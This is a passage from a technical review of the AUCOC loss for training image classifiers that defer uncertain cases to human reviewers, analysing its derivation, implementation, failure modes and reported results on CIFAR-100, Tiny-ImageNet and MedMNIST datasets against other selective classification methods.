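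The last line of Sangalli and colleagues' derivation appears to contain a typing error. Where the formula above has $m(r_0)[K(r_n)-K(r_0-r_n)]$, theirs subtracts $\exp(-(r_0-r_n)^2/2\alpha^2)$ from itself, so the term vanishes. The first exponential should be $\exp(-r_n^2/2\alpha^2)$. A simple check supports this. Raising every confidence by the same amount leaves the order unchanged, so the pushes should cancel, apart from effects at the ends of the range. They do cancel in the corrected formula, because $m(r_0)$ is exactly the kernel-weighted average of the $c_n$. The printed formula moves right labels up but has no downward push to cancel this.

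The factor $1/(1-\tau_0)$ concentrates the loss on the top of the ranking. It is 2 at a deferral rate of 50%, 10 at 90% and 100 at 99%. This agrees with the error weights Zhou and colleagues derived for AURC. An error ranked above a share $G$ of the cases has weight $-\ln(1-G)$, which grows at the rate $1/(1-G)$ as the error moves up. The gradient on a confidence also depends on how many cases have similar confidences, since a small rise overtakes more cases when there are many nearby.

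Weighting the most confident predictions so heavily is a weakness when labels are unreliable, and Traub and colleagues criticise AURC for the same reason. If the network confidently gives the right answer for a mislabelled training image, the loss treats that answer as a confident error and produces a large gradient against it.

### Using the probability of the true class

With 0/1 correctness, training can improve the area for a wrong prediction only by lowering its confidence. If the network calls a melanoma benign with confidence 0.70, the gradient lowers the probability of "benign". With several classes, the freed probability goes to the others in proportion to their current probabilities, since nothing in the loss favours the true class.

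Sangalli and colleagues replace $c_n$ in the training loss with $q_n$, the probability that the network gives to the true class, because they say misclassified cases otherwise have a gradient of zero. That is correct for the misprinted formula, but the full gradient still lowers the network's confidence in wrong labels. The practical argument for the replacement still holds, because $q_n$ adds a direct push towards the true class and they report better results with it.

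The replacement also changes the quantity that training maximises. A correct label now counts as the network's confidence in it instead of 1, and a wrong label counts as the probability the network gives the true class. Suppose this probability is 0.25 for every mistake the five-image models make. With exact ranks instead of kernels, Model A's area falls from 0.870 to 0.657 and Model B's from 0.703 to 0.568. Model A is still better. Its ranking is already perfect, so its AUCOC could rise only if it made fewer mistakes, but the new quantity can rise if the network becomes more confident in its correct labels.

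In a large sample and with narrow kernels, the new quantity is

$$1-E\big[-\ln(1-G)\,(1-q)\big]$$

which is 1 minus AURC with each case's loss equal to $1-q$ instead of 0 or 1. Training now acts through two routes. One is the comparison with neighbours, with $q_n$ in place of $c_n$. The other raises the probability of the true class in every case, in proportion to the AURC weight, which is nearly zero for the least confident cases. A hesitant mistake therefore gets very little help from this loss.

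### Why it accompanies an ordinary loss

Sangalli and colleagues found that the AUCOC loss converges very slowly when used on its own. They attribute this to its being the logarithm of a sum, $-\log\sum_n z_n$, where each $z_n$ lies between 0 and 1, whereas cross-entropy is a sum of logarithms, $-\sum_n\log z_n$. Raising a very small $z_n$ hardly changes the AUCOC loss but greatly reduces cross-entropy.

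The difference is large for a network that is still making bad mistakes. Suppose an image's true class has probability $q=0.01$, in a batch with an estimated area of 0.5. Networks compute class probabilities from raw scores, so we can compare the size of each loss's gradient with respect to the true class's raw score. Leaving out the shared factor $1/N$, this is $1-q=0.99$ for cross-entropy. For the AUCOC loss, the part of the gradient that comes through the true-class probability has size $w\,q(1-q)/\mathrm{AUCOC}$, where $w$ is the AURC weight. With an average weight of 1, this is 0.02, about fifty times smaller. It is smaller still for low-confidence cases, which are common in an untrained network.

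An obvious remedy is to move the logarithm inside the sum. Jensen's inequality, a general result about averages of curved functions, guarantees that this gives an upper bound on the loss. In terms of ranks, the bound is

$$-\log\Big(\frac1N\sum_n w_nq_n\Big)\le\frac1N\sum_n w_n(-\log q_n)$$

The right-hand side is cross-entropy with the AURC weights, so its gradients are strong. But the two sides can be far apart. For two cases with equal weights and true-class probabilities of 1 and 0.01, the left side is 0.68 and the right side is 2.30. Almost all of the bound comes from the low-probability case, and lowering the bound may not improve the area much. Sangalli and colleagues tried training on the bound and did not get a satisfactory AUCOC.

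Despite their result, weighted cross-entropy may work in some settings. Zhou and colleagues lowered AURC with a rank-based version of the same expression, but they were fine-tuning networks that had already learned the task. Such networks probably give the true class a very low probability less often, and the bound is loose when that probability is very low.

For training from scratch, Sangalli and colleagues add the AUCOC loss to an ordinary one:

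$$L=L_{\text{ordinary}}-\lambda\log(\mathrm{AUCOC})$$

The ordinary loss is either cross-entropy or focal loss. Focal loss reduces the influence of easy images by multiplying each image's cross-entropy by $(1-q)^\gamma$, where $q$ is the probability the model gives the true class. The paper uses $\gamma=3$, so an image with $q=0.9$ keeps only a thousandth of its cross-entropy. The ordinary loss supplies strong gradients for badly misclassified images, and the AUCOC term acts mainly on the confident end of the ranking.

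They chose the weight $\lambda$ using validation data, and the best values all fell between 1 and 10. This range is plausible because the AUCOC loss is only 0.105 at an area of 0.9, so with a weight of 1 it could be small compared with the cross-entropy for much of training.

### One training step

The following pseudocode puts the pieces together. The function `stop` tells the software to treat a value as a constant when it computes gradients.

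```
Input: images x_1..x_N, labels y_1..y_N, network f, weight λ

P   ← softmax(f(x))                            class probabilities
r_n ← largest entry of P_n                     confidence
q_n ← entry of P_n for class y_n               true-class probability
α   ← stop( max(sd(r) · N^(-1/5), 0.0001) )    bandwidth
t   ← stop( r sorted from low to high )        thresholds

for k = 1..N:
    τ_k ← mean over n of  Φ((t_k - r_n)/α) - Φ(-r_n/α)
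    S_k ← mean over n of  q_n · [Φ((1 - r_n)/α) - Φ((t_k - r_n)/α)]
    m_k ← Σ_n q_n K(t_k - r_n)  /  Σ_n K(t_k - r_n)
    S_k ← S_k + stop(m_k) · (τ_k - stop(τ_k))
    a_k ← S_k / (1 - stop(τ_k))

A    ← Σ over k = 2..N of  (a_{k-1} + a_k)/2 · stop(τ_k - τ_{k-1})
loss ← cross_entropy(P, y) - λ · log(A)
update the weights of f using the gradient of loss
```

The second line for `S_k` adds zero to its value but gives the gradient its $m(r_0)$ term, which accounts for the threshold moving to keep the deferral rate constant. Omitting the line would have the same effect as the misprint. Sangalli and colleagues instead code the gradient formula directly, using the trapezoidal rule for its outer integral. Both methods require an extra $N^2$ kernel values, about 262,000 for a batch of 512, which take little computation compared with running a deep network.

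The AUCOC loss needs no new layers and no data about the reviewer. For CIFAR-100, Sangalli and colleagues trained a Wide-ResNet-28-10, a common image network, for 200 epochs (passes through the training data) in batches of 512. The learning rate, which controls the size of each weight update, started at 0.1 and fell tenfold after epochs 60, 120 and 160. These settings gave the best validation results with plain cross-entropy, so the team used them for every loss. For DermaMNIST, they trained a ResNet-50 for 100 epochs in batches of 128, with an initial learning rate of 0.0001. The AUCOC loss needed no additional epochs.

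Training usually saves several versions of the network, called checkpoints, and the developer keeps the one that does best on validation data. Sangalli and colleagues found that choosing by accuracy or by AUCOC led to similar accuracy, and that AUCOC gave the best results overall. Choosing by ECE gave very poor results, which is unsurprising because a network can be well calibrated and still useless. For example, a network that always assigns a probability of 1% to each of 100 equally common classes is right 1% of the time, so its ECE is zero.

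### Where the estimate can fail

The loss ranks each case only against the others in its batch. In a batch of 32, it treats the most confident case as being in roughly the top 3% of all cases, even if that case would rank in the top 0.1% or only in the top 5%. Zhou and colleagues derived a formula for how far AURC weights computed from a batch are from the weights in the whole population. The typical error is about 1.3 for the most confident case, whatever the batch size. For a case in the middle of the ranking, it is 0.17 with a batch of 32 and 0.09 with a batch of 128. Batch size also limits the largest possible weight, to 4.1 for 32 cases and 6.8 for 512. These figures are for weights computed from ranks. Smoothing the weights with kernels cannot add information about the top of the ranking that the batch doesn't contain.

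Small batches may also contain no mistakes, because late in training, networks often label nearly all their training images correctly. If the error rate is 1%, about 72% of batches of 32 have no mistakes, compared with fewer than 1% of batches of 512. The loss can still raise true-class probabilities in such a batch, but there are no wrong predictions to rank below the correct ones.

In practice, using smaller batches seems to have a modest effect. Sangalli and colleagues repeated the DermaMNIST training with smaller batches. With cross-entropy as the ordinary loss, AUCOC was 90.9% for batches of 128, 91.2% for 64 and 90.1% for 32. But their networks reached only about 75% test accuracy on DermaMNIST, so this doesn't test the case in which mistakes are rare. Wu and colleagues trained with the AUCOC loss on CIFAR-100 in batches of 64, an eighth of the size Sangalli and colleagues used for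 that dataset.

The kernels cause a different problem near confidence 1, where well-trained networks place many of their predictions. A bell curve centred on 0.97 extends beyond 1, the highest possible confidence. Suppose that half of a batch is classified correctly with confidence 0.97, the other half has much lower confidence, and the bandwidth is 0.05. At a threshold of 0.97, the true selective accuracy is 100%. Half of each kernel centred on 0.97 lies above the threshold, but more than half of that area is also above 1. The formula for $S$ excludes the area above 1, while $1-\tau_0$ includes it, so the estimated selective accuracy is only 45%.

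The estimate also leaves out the right-hand end of the curve in this example. The trapezoidal sum stops at a deferral rate of 75%, which is the estimated rate at the highest confidence in the batch.

The same leak affects the gradient through the term $-c_nK(1-r_n)$. With a bandwidth of 0.05, this term dominates for a correct label at 0.99 unless nearly all of its neighbours are wrong, and the loss then lowers the label's confidence, whereas cross-entropy would raise it. A standard correction, the reflection method, folds the part of each kernel that lies beyond 1 back into the range. Sangalli and colleagues tried it and saw no major improvement, but they suggest further work on boundary bias.

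Very high confidences can also become identical, because the computer rounds a softmax output to exactly 1 when it doesn't have enough digits to store the difference. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) measured how this affects the evaluation of trained classifiers. For a vision transformer, a type of image network, tested on CIFAR-10, rounding errors occurred at a rate of 82% with 32-bit numbers, the default precision. Switching to 64-bit numbers raised the AUROC for separating right labels from wrong ones from 85.9% to 94.9%. Convolutional networks, the older type that Sangalli and colleagues used, lost little at 32 bits. They lost more at 16 bits, where AURC on CIFAR-100 was 0.087 instead of 0.077.

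Once a confidence has rounded to 1, small changes in the raw scores no longer affect it. The AUCOC loss therefore has no gradient to lower the confidence of a wrong prediction at 1, even though this is the most damaging error under AUCOC. Cross-entropy still has a gradient there if the software computes it from the raw scores. If every confidence in a batch is identical, Scott's rule gives a bandwidth of zero and the formulas divide by zero, so the pseudocode sets a minimum bandwidth.

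*A Call to Reflect* recommends 64-bit raw scores or temperature scaling before the softmax. The 64-bit scores are easy to use for the AUCOC term alone, even when the rest of the network runs at 16 bits. Ties also matter when a developer compares checkpoints by AUCOC, because the result could depend on the order of images in a file. The averaging rule in *ShiftGuard* removes this dependence.

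## What training with the AUCOC loss achieved

Sangalli and colleagues tested the loss on five image datasets. CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet contain everyday photographs, and Tiny-ImageNet has 200 classes of 64-by-64-pixel images. The other three come from *MedMNIST v2* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2023), a collection of 28-by-28-pixel medical images. DermaMNIST covers seven kinds of skin lesion, RetinaMNIST covers five grades of diabetic eye disease, and TissueMNIST covers eight types of kidney cell. The researchers trained a Wide-ResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-100 and a ResNet-50 on the other four.

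Sangalli and colleagues compared the AUCOC loss with nine baselines, which used the same networks without it. Three were cross-entropy, focal loss, and an adaptive focal loss that varies its settings from image to image. The other six added one of three calibration losses to either cross-entropy or focal loss. These were MMCE, which estimates calibration error with kernels, soft ECE, a smooth version of ECE, and soft AvUC, which rewards a network for being certain when right and uncertain when wrong. Sangalli and colleagues also tried the AUCOC loss with cross-entropy and with focal loss. They trained each network three times and reported the averages but not the spread between runs.

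### How many reviews the loss saves

With cross-entropy alone, the CIFAR-100 network had to defer 29.03% of the test images to be 90% accurate on the rest. With the AUCOC loss added, it had to defer 21.60%. The best baseline at this accuracy, cross-entropy with soft AvUC, deferred 24.62%. Of the 10,000 test images, people would therefore review 743 fewer with the AUCOC loss than with cross-entropy alone, and 302 fewer than with the best baseline.

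The next table does the same for the other datasets. Each row compares the baseline that deferred least on the test images with the version of the AUCOC loss that deferred least. This slightly favours the baselines, since there are nine of them and only two versions of the AUCOC loss.

| Test set (images) | Selective accuracy | Deferred, cross-entropy | Deferred, best baseline | Deferred, AUCOC loss | Reviews saved against cross-entropy | Reviews saved against best baseline |
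|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 (10,000) | 90% | 29.03% | 24.62% | 21.60% | 743 | 302 |
| | 95% | 44.61% | 40.14% | 36.68% | 793 | 346 |
| Tiny-ImageNet (10,000) | 65% | 39.88% | 35.83% | 34.78% | 510 | 105 |
| | 75% | 56.29% | 53.21% | 52.01% | 428 | 120 |
| DermaMNIST (2,005) | 90% | 43.51% | 40.63% | 37.30% | 125 | 67 |
| | 95% | 56.21% | 53.90% | 52.70% | 70 | 24 |
| RetinaMNIST (400) | 65% | 39.53% | 39.45% | 38.33% | 5 | 4 |
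| | 75% | 68.58% | 55.83% | 53.81% | 59 | 8 |
| TissueMNIST (47,280) | 90% | 68.60% | 68.60% | 67.21% | 657 | 657 |
| | 95% | 81.95% | 81.70% | 77.80% | 1,962 | 1,844 |

The AUCOC loss has the lowest deferral rate in every row, but the margins vary widely. On RetinaMNIST at 65% accuracy, the margin is four or five images out of 400. On TissueMNIST at 90% accuracy, only the version with focal loss reduces deferrals. The version with cross-entropy defers 68.60% of images, the same as cross-entropy alone.

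Sangalli and colleagues argue that consistency is an advantage in itself, because no baseline came close on every dataset. Cross-entropy with soft AvUC, for example, was the best baseline on CIFAR-100 at 90% accuracy, but at 95% it deferred 45.00% of cases, more than plain cross-entropy did, and on DermaMNIST its AUCOC was slightly lower than that of plain cross-entropy. A developer would not know in advance which baseline suits a new dataset.

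Deferring fewer images at the same selective accuracy also leaves more mistakes uncorrected. On CIFAR-100 at 90% selective accuracy, the cross-entropy network keeps 7,097 images and gets about 710 wrong, while the network trained with the AUCOC loss keeps 7,840 and gets 784 wrong. If reviewers corrected every mistake among the deferred images, the AUCOC network would require less manual work but leave 74 more errors. A clinic could raise the threshold and spend some of the saved time reviewing more images to remove those extra errors.

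The accuracy and AUCOC columns appear to be swapped in the TissueMNIST results. As printed, cross-entropy has an accuracy of 83.34% and an AUCOC of 65.91%. AUCOC is the average selective accuracy over all deferral rates, so these figures would mean that deferring the least confident cases made the network less accurate on average. Yet the same network reached selective accuracies of 90% and 95%. Yang and colleagues also measured an accuracy of 68.0% for a ResNet-50 on this dataset, close to the figure printed as AUCOC. The swap would not affect the deferral rates, which are in separate columns.

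### Accuracy or ranking

Higher accuracy and better ranking both reduce the number of reviews. Sangalli and colleagues did not separate these effects, but their averages are enough for an estimate. With accuracy $a$, excess AURC in a large sample is about $a-a\ln a-\mathrm{AUCOC}$. For the AUCOC loss on CIFAR-100, this is 0.7894 + 0.1867 − 0.9449 = 0.031. The values below come from the same calculation and are not in the paper. The number in brackets is the excess on Cattelan and Silva's scale, where 0 is a perfect ranking and 1 is a random one.

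| Dataset | Cross-entropy | Baseline with the highest AUCOC | AUCOC loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 0.053 (0.25) | 0.033 (0.17) | 0.031 (0.17) |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 0.102 (0.29) | 0.094 (0.27) | 0.095 (0.27) |
| DermaMNIST | 0.057 (0.24) | 0.054 (0.23) | 0.052 (0.24) |
| RetinaMNIST | 0.146 (0.43) | 0.146 (0.43) | 0.142 (0.42) |
| TissueMNIST, columns swapped back | 0.100 (0.37) | 0.095 (0.35) | 0.094 (0.35) |

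On CIFAR-100, training with the AUCOC loss raised AUCOC by 3.06 percentage points over cross-entropy, with about 2.2 points coming from better ranking and 0.8 from higher accuracy. The gain over the best baseline was only 0.50 points, about 0.3 of which came from accuracy. On Tiny-ImageNet, the whole gain over the best baseline came from accuracy. The bracketed values, which adjust for accuracy, are almost the same for the AUCOC loss and the best baseline on every dataset.

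This result is surprising for a loss designed to improve ranking. A likely reason is that training uses true-class probabilities, which rewards accuracy directly. The estimate is limited because it relies on averages of three runs, and because a more accurate network may be left with harder mistakes, which are also harder to rank.

On CIFAR-100, cross-entropy's ranking problem is mainly among its most confident predictions. The published figures give the total area under each curve and three points on it, for no deferral and for selective accuracies of 90% and 95%. If straight lines join the points, the remaining area implies an average selective risk of about 4.4% for cross-entropy at coverages below 55%, so its accuracy barely improves after reaching 95%. The same calculation gives about 1.6% for the AUCOC loss at coverages below 63%. This difference would matter to a clinic that wanted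 98% accuracy. However, plain focal loss also gives about 1.6%, and its excess AURC is 0.034. An existing loss that is simpler to use could therefore provide most of the improvement in ranking over cross-entropy.

At the 90% operating point, ranking made little difference to the workload. The cross-entropy network misclassified 2,429 of the 10,000 images. About 710 of those were among the images it kept, so it had misclassified about 1,719 of the 2,903 images it deferred, or 59%. The share was 60% for the best baseline and 61% for the AUCOC loss. The workload fell mainly because the network trained with the AUCOC loss made fewer mistakes overall, 2,106 compared with 2,429 for cross-entropy.

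One further experiment gives more support to the AUCOC loss as a way to improve ranking. Sangalli and colleagues swapped the two networks, using ResNet-50 for CIFAR-100 and Wide-ResNet-28-10 for Tiny-ImageNet. On CIFAR-100, excess AURC was 0.030 with the AUCOC loss, 0.038 for the baseline with the highest AUCOC and 0.051 with cross-entropy. After adjusting for accuracy, the AUCOC loss was still better than that baseline, at 0.145 against 0.176. At 90% selective accuracy, the model trained with the AUCOC loss deferred 28.39% of the images, compared with 31.02% for the best baseline. On Tiny-ImageNet, the AUCOC loss and the best baseline were again level, at 0.090. Each network was trained only once with each loss, so the CIFAR-100 result could be due to chance.

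### How strong the comparison is

If much of the gain comes from accuracy, it matters whether the baselines were as accurate as they could have been. *Wide Residual Networks* (2016) reports a test error of 19.25% on CIFAR-100 for the Wide-ResNet-28-10, or 80.75% accuracy. With the same design, Sangalli and colleagues' cross-entropy baseline reached 75.71%, and their best network with the AUCOC loss reached 78.94%. The training settings differed, and they set aside 5,000 of the 50,000 training images for validation. Even so, a gap of five percentage points suggests their baseline was undertrained.

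A more accurate network could greatly reduce the number of images people have to review. Suppose that a cross-entropy network with 80.75% accuracy had misclassified 59% of the images it deferred, the same share as the baseline. It would then reach 90% selective accuracy by deferring about 19% of the images, less than the 21.60% needed with the AUCOC loss. The AUCOC loss might improve this stronger network too, but the experiments do not test that.

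The medical baselines also look somewhat weak. Yang and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 with cross-entropy and got 73.5% accuracy on DermaMNIST, compared with 71.59% for Sangalli and colleagues. A smaller ResNet-18, given the same images enlarged to 224 pixels, reached 75.4%, above the 74.80% of the best AUCOC-trained network in the main experiments. On TissueMNIST, Yang and colleagues' ordinary ResNet-50 was also ahead, at 68.0% against 67.16%. Tuning may explain some of the difference on DermaMNIST, where Yang and colleagues used a learning rate ten times higher.

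Tuning could also have favoured the AUCOC loss. Sangalli and colleagues chose its weight $\lambda$ on validation data, but for the baselines' settings they used the best values from the original papers where those existed. Those values might not be the best under a new training schedule.

They used a permutation test to check whether the differences could be due to chance. The test repeatedly shuffles results between two methods and counts how often the shuffled gap is as large as the real one. With 1,000 shuffles, they found a p-value far below 1% for every comparison between the best version of the AUCOC loss and the best baseline. They do not explain what they shuffled. They can't have shuffled whole training runs, because there are only 20 ways to divide six runs into two groups of three, so the smallest possible p-value would be 5%. They probably shuffled predictions for individual images.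 Such a test can show that the trained networks differ on images of the same kind, but not that the difference would persist if the networks were retrained.

Even the narrower claim is doubtful for accuracy on RetinaMNIST. The highest accuracy was 53.58% with the AUCOC loss and 52.25% with a baseline, a difference of 16 correct answers in 1,200 (three runs on 400 images). That difference would give a p-value below 1% only if one network was right and the other wrong on fewer than about 50 of the 1,200 predictions. Separately trained networks that misclassify nearly half the images would normally differ in this way on many more.

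The paper doesn't compare the AUCOC loss with training methods for selective classification, such as Deep Gamblers, although these already existed. Sangalli and colleagues wrote that there was no direct literature for comparison, so they used mostly calibration losses as baselines. They also didn't include an ensemble, the approach that later worked best for Rabanser and Papernot.

### Calibration, unfamiliar images and rare classes

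The AUCOC loss is not designed to improve calibration, and its effect on calibration varied by dataset. After temperature scaling, the version with focal loss had the lowest ECE of all the methods on CIFAR-100, at 1.34%. On RetinaMNIST, the version with cross-entropy had the lowest, at 8.15%. But on DermaMNIST, the two versions had the highest ECEs, at 5.10% and 5.70%, compared with 3.07% for plain cross-entropy. Sangalli and colleagues describe calibration as on par with the baselines, which overstates the DermaMNIST results.

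The results look better on the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the correct answer, so lower is better. One of the two versions of the AUCOC loss had the lowest Brier score on all five datasets. On DermaMNIST, for example, it was 35.46 with the AUCOC loss and focal loss combined, and 38.11 with cross-entropy. These results fit with the gains in accuracy, because the Brier score rewards accuracy as well as calibration.

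Smaller batches had little effect on AUCOC, but they made calibration worse. When the AUCOC loss was added to cross-entropy on DermaMNIST, ECE rose from 5.70% at a batch size of 128 to 11.00% at 64 and 15.50% at 32. Sangalli and colleagues do not say whether they applied temperature scaling to the smaller-batch runs, so part of the increase may come from leaving it out. A clinic that wants to read confidence as a probability should recheck calibration after changing the batch size.

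Out-of-distribution detection means recognising inputs unlike the training data. A deferral system needs this because a network might otherwise label an unfamiliar image confidently. Sangalli and colleagues measured how well the confidence of networks trained on CIFAR-100 separated ordinary test images from unfamiliar ones. When the unfamiliar images came from SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, the AUROC was 77.42% with cross-entropy, 80.30% with the best baseline and 82.03% with the AUCOC loss. An AUROC of 82% means that if one ordinary and one unfamiliar image are picked at random, the network is more confident about the unfamiliar one nearly a fifth of the time.

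The improvement was smaller for CIFAR-100 images with added noise, blur and other damage. Averaged over 15 kinds of damage, the AUROC was 68.00% with the AUCOC loss and 67.34% for the best baseline. This test is less relevant to deferral, because a blurred photograph doesn't need to be deferred if the network still labels it correctly. Selective accuracy on the damaged images would be a more useful measure, but the paper does not report it.

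Sangalli and colleagues also tried three detection scores other than confidence, and the AUCOC loss gave the highest AUROC with each of them on both SVHN and the images with added noise. The exact SVHN values for two of these scores are uncertain because they are identical to the averages for damaged images in the main table, which looks like a copying error. A preprint gives different figures, such as 86.56% instead of 69.51% for one score, but the AUCOC loss still ranks first.

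The gains were larger when some classes had few training examples. Sangalli and colleagues removed images from CIFAR-100 so that the largest class had 10, 50 or 100 times as many training images as the smallest. If the largest class has 500 images, a ratio of 100 leaves five in the smallest. Training with the AUCOC loss and cross-entropy together gave a higher AUCOC than the best baseline, by 0.54 percentage points at a ratio of 10, 1.83 at 50 and 2.13 at 100. Most of the gain at a ratio of 100 came from higher accuracy, which was 49.63% compared with the baseline's 47.07%.

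This result is encouraging because medical data often includes rare classes. But the paper gives only overall figures, not results for each class, so a network may have improved mostly on common classes while still making confident mistakes on rare ones.

### Conditions the experiments did not cover

The experiments count how many images would go to an expert, counting each image equally, but no person reviewed the deferred images. In practice, the expert may also get some of them wrong. Deferred lesions may take longer to diagnose than the others, so cutting DermaMNIST referrals by 14%, from 43.51% to 37.30% of all images, might not save 14% of a dermatologist's time.

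The deferral rates also assume that the clinic knows the right threshold, because Sangalli and colleagues read them from curves drawn with the test labels. A clinic would have to choose its threshold using other data, so its selective accuracy on new patients could be above or below 90%.

The medical images were far smaller than those doctors use. The original lesion photographs were 600 by 450 pixels, about 344 times as many pixels as the DermaMNIST versions. Yang and colleagues warn against clinical use of the collection because shrinking an image can remove signs of disease. A network working with full-sized images might make different mistakes, and the AUCOC loss might help it more or less. RetinaMNIST's classes are also grades of severity, so an eye clinic would consider a mistake of four grades worse than a mistake of one, but AUCOC treats them as equally bad.

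There is little evidence on larger collections of full-sized photographs. The preprint includes an ImageNet run of only 15 epochs. The model trained with cross-entropy reached 20.19% accuracy and had to defer 91.43% of the images to reach 65% selective accuracy. With the AUCOC loss, accuracy was 23.36% and the model had to defer 87.47%. By comparison, Wu and colleagues trained a smaller network on ImageNet for 150 epochs with their own method and reached about 74% accuracy. The short run suggests that the AUCOC loss can speed up early training on a large dataset, but the advantage could disappear with longer training.

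Sangalli and colleagues have published their code, which makes independent tests easier. Wu and colleagues have since compared the loss with other methods on CIFAR-100. They used a different network, VGG16, and measured selective risk at fixed coverages.

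## Using the loss for selective classification at a fixed coverage

A clinic often knows in advance how many cases its staff can review. If its dermatologist has time for one image in five, the program has to classify the other 80%, and the clinic wants the lowest selective risk at that coverage. This is the usual aim of selective classification, but the AUCOC loss optimizes average performance over all deferral rates, including many that the clinic will never use.

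The model that is better for one goal can be worse for the other. Suppose Models C and D each label five lesions and get three right. In order from most to least confident, Model C's labels are right, right, wrong, wrong, right, and Model D's are wrong, right, right, right, wrong.

| Coverage | Selective accuracy of C | Selective accuracy of D |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 100% | 0% |
| 40% | 100% | 50% |
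| 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 80% | 50% | 75% |
| 100% | 60% | 60% |

Model C has a much higher AUCOC than Model D, 0.753 against 0.503. But the curves meet at 60% coverage, and at 80% Model C is wrong on two of the four images it keeps, while Model D is wrong on only one, so the clinic should choose Model D.

The disagreement arises because selective risk and AURC weight errors differently. At a fixed coverage $\phi$, selective risk gives each error among the kept cases a weight of $1/\phi$ and each error among the deferred cases a weight of zero. Averaging these weights over all coverages gives the AURC weight, which is $-\ln(1-G)$ for an error ranked above a share $G$ of the cases. At 80% coverage, every kept error has a weight of 1.25, wherever it ranks. Under AURC, an error right at the cut-off has a weight of only 0.22, and one ranked above 99% of the cases has a weight of 4.6. Training for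 the area therefore strongly affects the order of the kept images, which makes no difference to this clinic, and does little to move mistakes across the cut-off.

### The AUCOC loss on CIFAR-100

Wu and colleagues tested the AUCOC loss on selective classification as one of several related methods to compare with their own. They trained VGG16, an older convolutional network, on CIFAR-100 for 300 epochs and measured selective risk at 13 coverages, averaging five trials. Training with the loss doesn't require a target coverage, so the same trained network can be used at all 13. The next table compares the loss's results with those for softmax response, which come from a separate table in the same paper.

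| Coverage | Selective risk, softmax response | Selective risk, AUCOC loss | Change in errors per 10,000 test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 27.19% | 26.75% | −44.0 |
| 80% | 17.09% | 16.21% | −70.4 |
| 50% | 4.36% | 4.21% | −7.5 |
| 40% | 2.18% | 2.31% | +5.2 |
| 20% | 0.78% | 1.26% | +9.6 |
| 10% | 0.58% | 0.88% | +3.0 |

The AUCOC loss did better at every measured coverage from 50% up and worse at every one from 40% down. Wu and colleagues did not test whether these differences could be due to chance. Based on the spread between trials, the differences at 80% and 20% are each more than four times their standard error, so both are probably real for this network. The difference at 50% is only about twice its standard error.

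The two curves in these real results cross. Joining the 13 points with straight lines gives an AUCOC of about 91.9% for the AUCOC loss and 91.8% for softmax response. The AUCOC loss produced a slightly larger area, as intended, but a user who needed 20% coverage would have done better with softmax response.

The gain is far smaller than the 3.06 percentage points that Sangalli and colleagues found on the same dataset. The loss cut the deferral rate needed for 90% selective accuracy from about 35.0% to 33.5% (interpolated between measured points), compared with a cut of more than seven percentage points in their test.

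The most likely reason is that the baseline ranked its predictions better. The plain VGG16 network had an excess AURC of about 0.041, compared with 0.053 for the cross-entropy network of Sangalli and colleagues, although it was less accurate. Its selective risk averaged about 1.5% at coverages below 50%, so it made few of the confident mistakes that the AUCOC loss had corrected in the original experiments. Training with the AUCOC loss left excess AURC at 0.041, so the small gain in area came entirely from higher accuracy.

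The AUCOC loss did compare well with the calibration losses that Sangalli and colleagues had used as baselines, which were focal loss, adaptive focal loss, MMCE, soft ECE and soft AvUC. It had the lowest selective risk of the six at 11 of the 13 coverages. Focal loss, which had ranked confident predictions well in the original experiments, did worst here at low coverage. The network trained with it misclassified 5.05% of the tenth of the images it was most confident about, so focal loss's good result in the original experiments does not carry over to every network. The figures for the calibration losses may be less reliable than the rest, because several of those at 10% coverage can't be averages of five error counts out of 1,000, though they could be averages of two.

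### Why it may lose at low coverage

The loss puts the most weight on confident errors, so it seems odd that it does worst among confident predictions. Wu and colleagues give no reason, so the explanations below are conjecture.

One explanation is that there was little to gain in the most confident fifth of predictions. The softmax-response network got roughly 2,719 images wrong, and only about 16 of them were in that fifth. Each of those errors has a large weight, but together they make up only about 5% of AURC. Training can increase AUCOC more by correcting some of the other 2,700 errors, even if this adds ten errors in the most confident fifth.

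Batch size could also matter, since the most confident tenth of a batch of 64 is only six images. Retraining with batches of 512, the size Sangalli and colleagues used, would test this.

A third possibility is that the network had nearly memorised its training images by the end. With few mistakes left to rank, the loss would mainly raise confidences that were already high, and this might also raise the network's confidence in its wrong predictions on test images.

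At 30% coverage and below, all six related losses had a higher selective risk than softmax response, which suggests a more general cause. Focal loss and the calibration losses both discourage very high confidences, which could push the top confidences so close together that their order is mostly noise. The AUCOC loss may have a similar effect where its kernels extend past a confidence of 1. The weight $\lambda$ on the AUCOC term is also unknown, because Wu and colleagues do not list the value they used.

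### Networks that learn to abstain

Other methods build abstention into the network. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2019) designed the most direct of these, SelectiveNet, for one coverage at a time. They compare it to an exam in which students answer any five of ten questions. A student who studies only the five easiest topics should do better than one who studies all ten.

SelectiveNet has three sets of output layers, or heads, on top of a shared network. The prediction head labels the image. The selection head gives a number $g$ between 0 and 1, where a high number means the network should answer. An auxiliary head also labels the image, but only during training. If $\ell_n$ is the prediction head's loss on image $n$, $\ell'_n$ is the auxiliary head's, $\bar g$ is the average of $g$ and $\phi_0$ is the target coverage, the training loss is

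$$L=\alpha\left[\frac{\sum_n g_n\ell_n}{\sum_n g_n}+\mu\max(0,\phi_0-\bar g)^2\right]+(1-\alpha)\frac1N\sum_n\ell'_n$$

The fraction is a smooth version of selective risk. The network can lower it by reducing $g$ on images with high loss, which also reduces their influence on the prediction head. The squared term stops the network from rejecting too many images. With $\mu=32$, as in the experiments, an average $g$ of 0.7 against a target of 0.8 adds a penalty of 0.32. The auxiliary head makes the shared layers learn from every image. Without it, the network would settle on a subset of the training images before learning useful features, and would overfit to the wrong images.

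On CIFAR-10, SelectiveNet had a selective risk of 0.86% at 80% coverage, compared with 1.05% for softmax response. Geifman and El-Yaniv also trained networks for five different target coverages and tested each one at all five. At 70% coverage, the network trained for 70% had a risk of 0.32%, while the one trained for 90% had a risk of 0.51%, worse than the 0.42% of softmax response. At 90% coverage, the network trained for 70% had a risk of 2.65%, compared with 2.43% for the network trained for 90%. Smaller mismatches raised the risk little or not at all. A clinic therefore needs a new network only if its coverage changes a lot, and with the AUCOC loss it doesn't need one even then.

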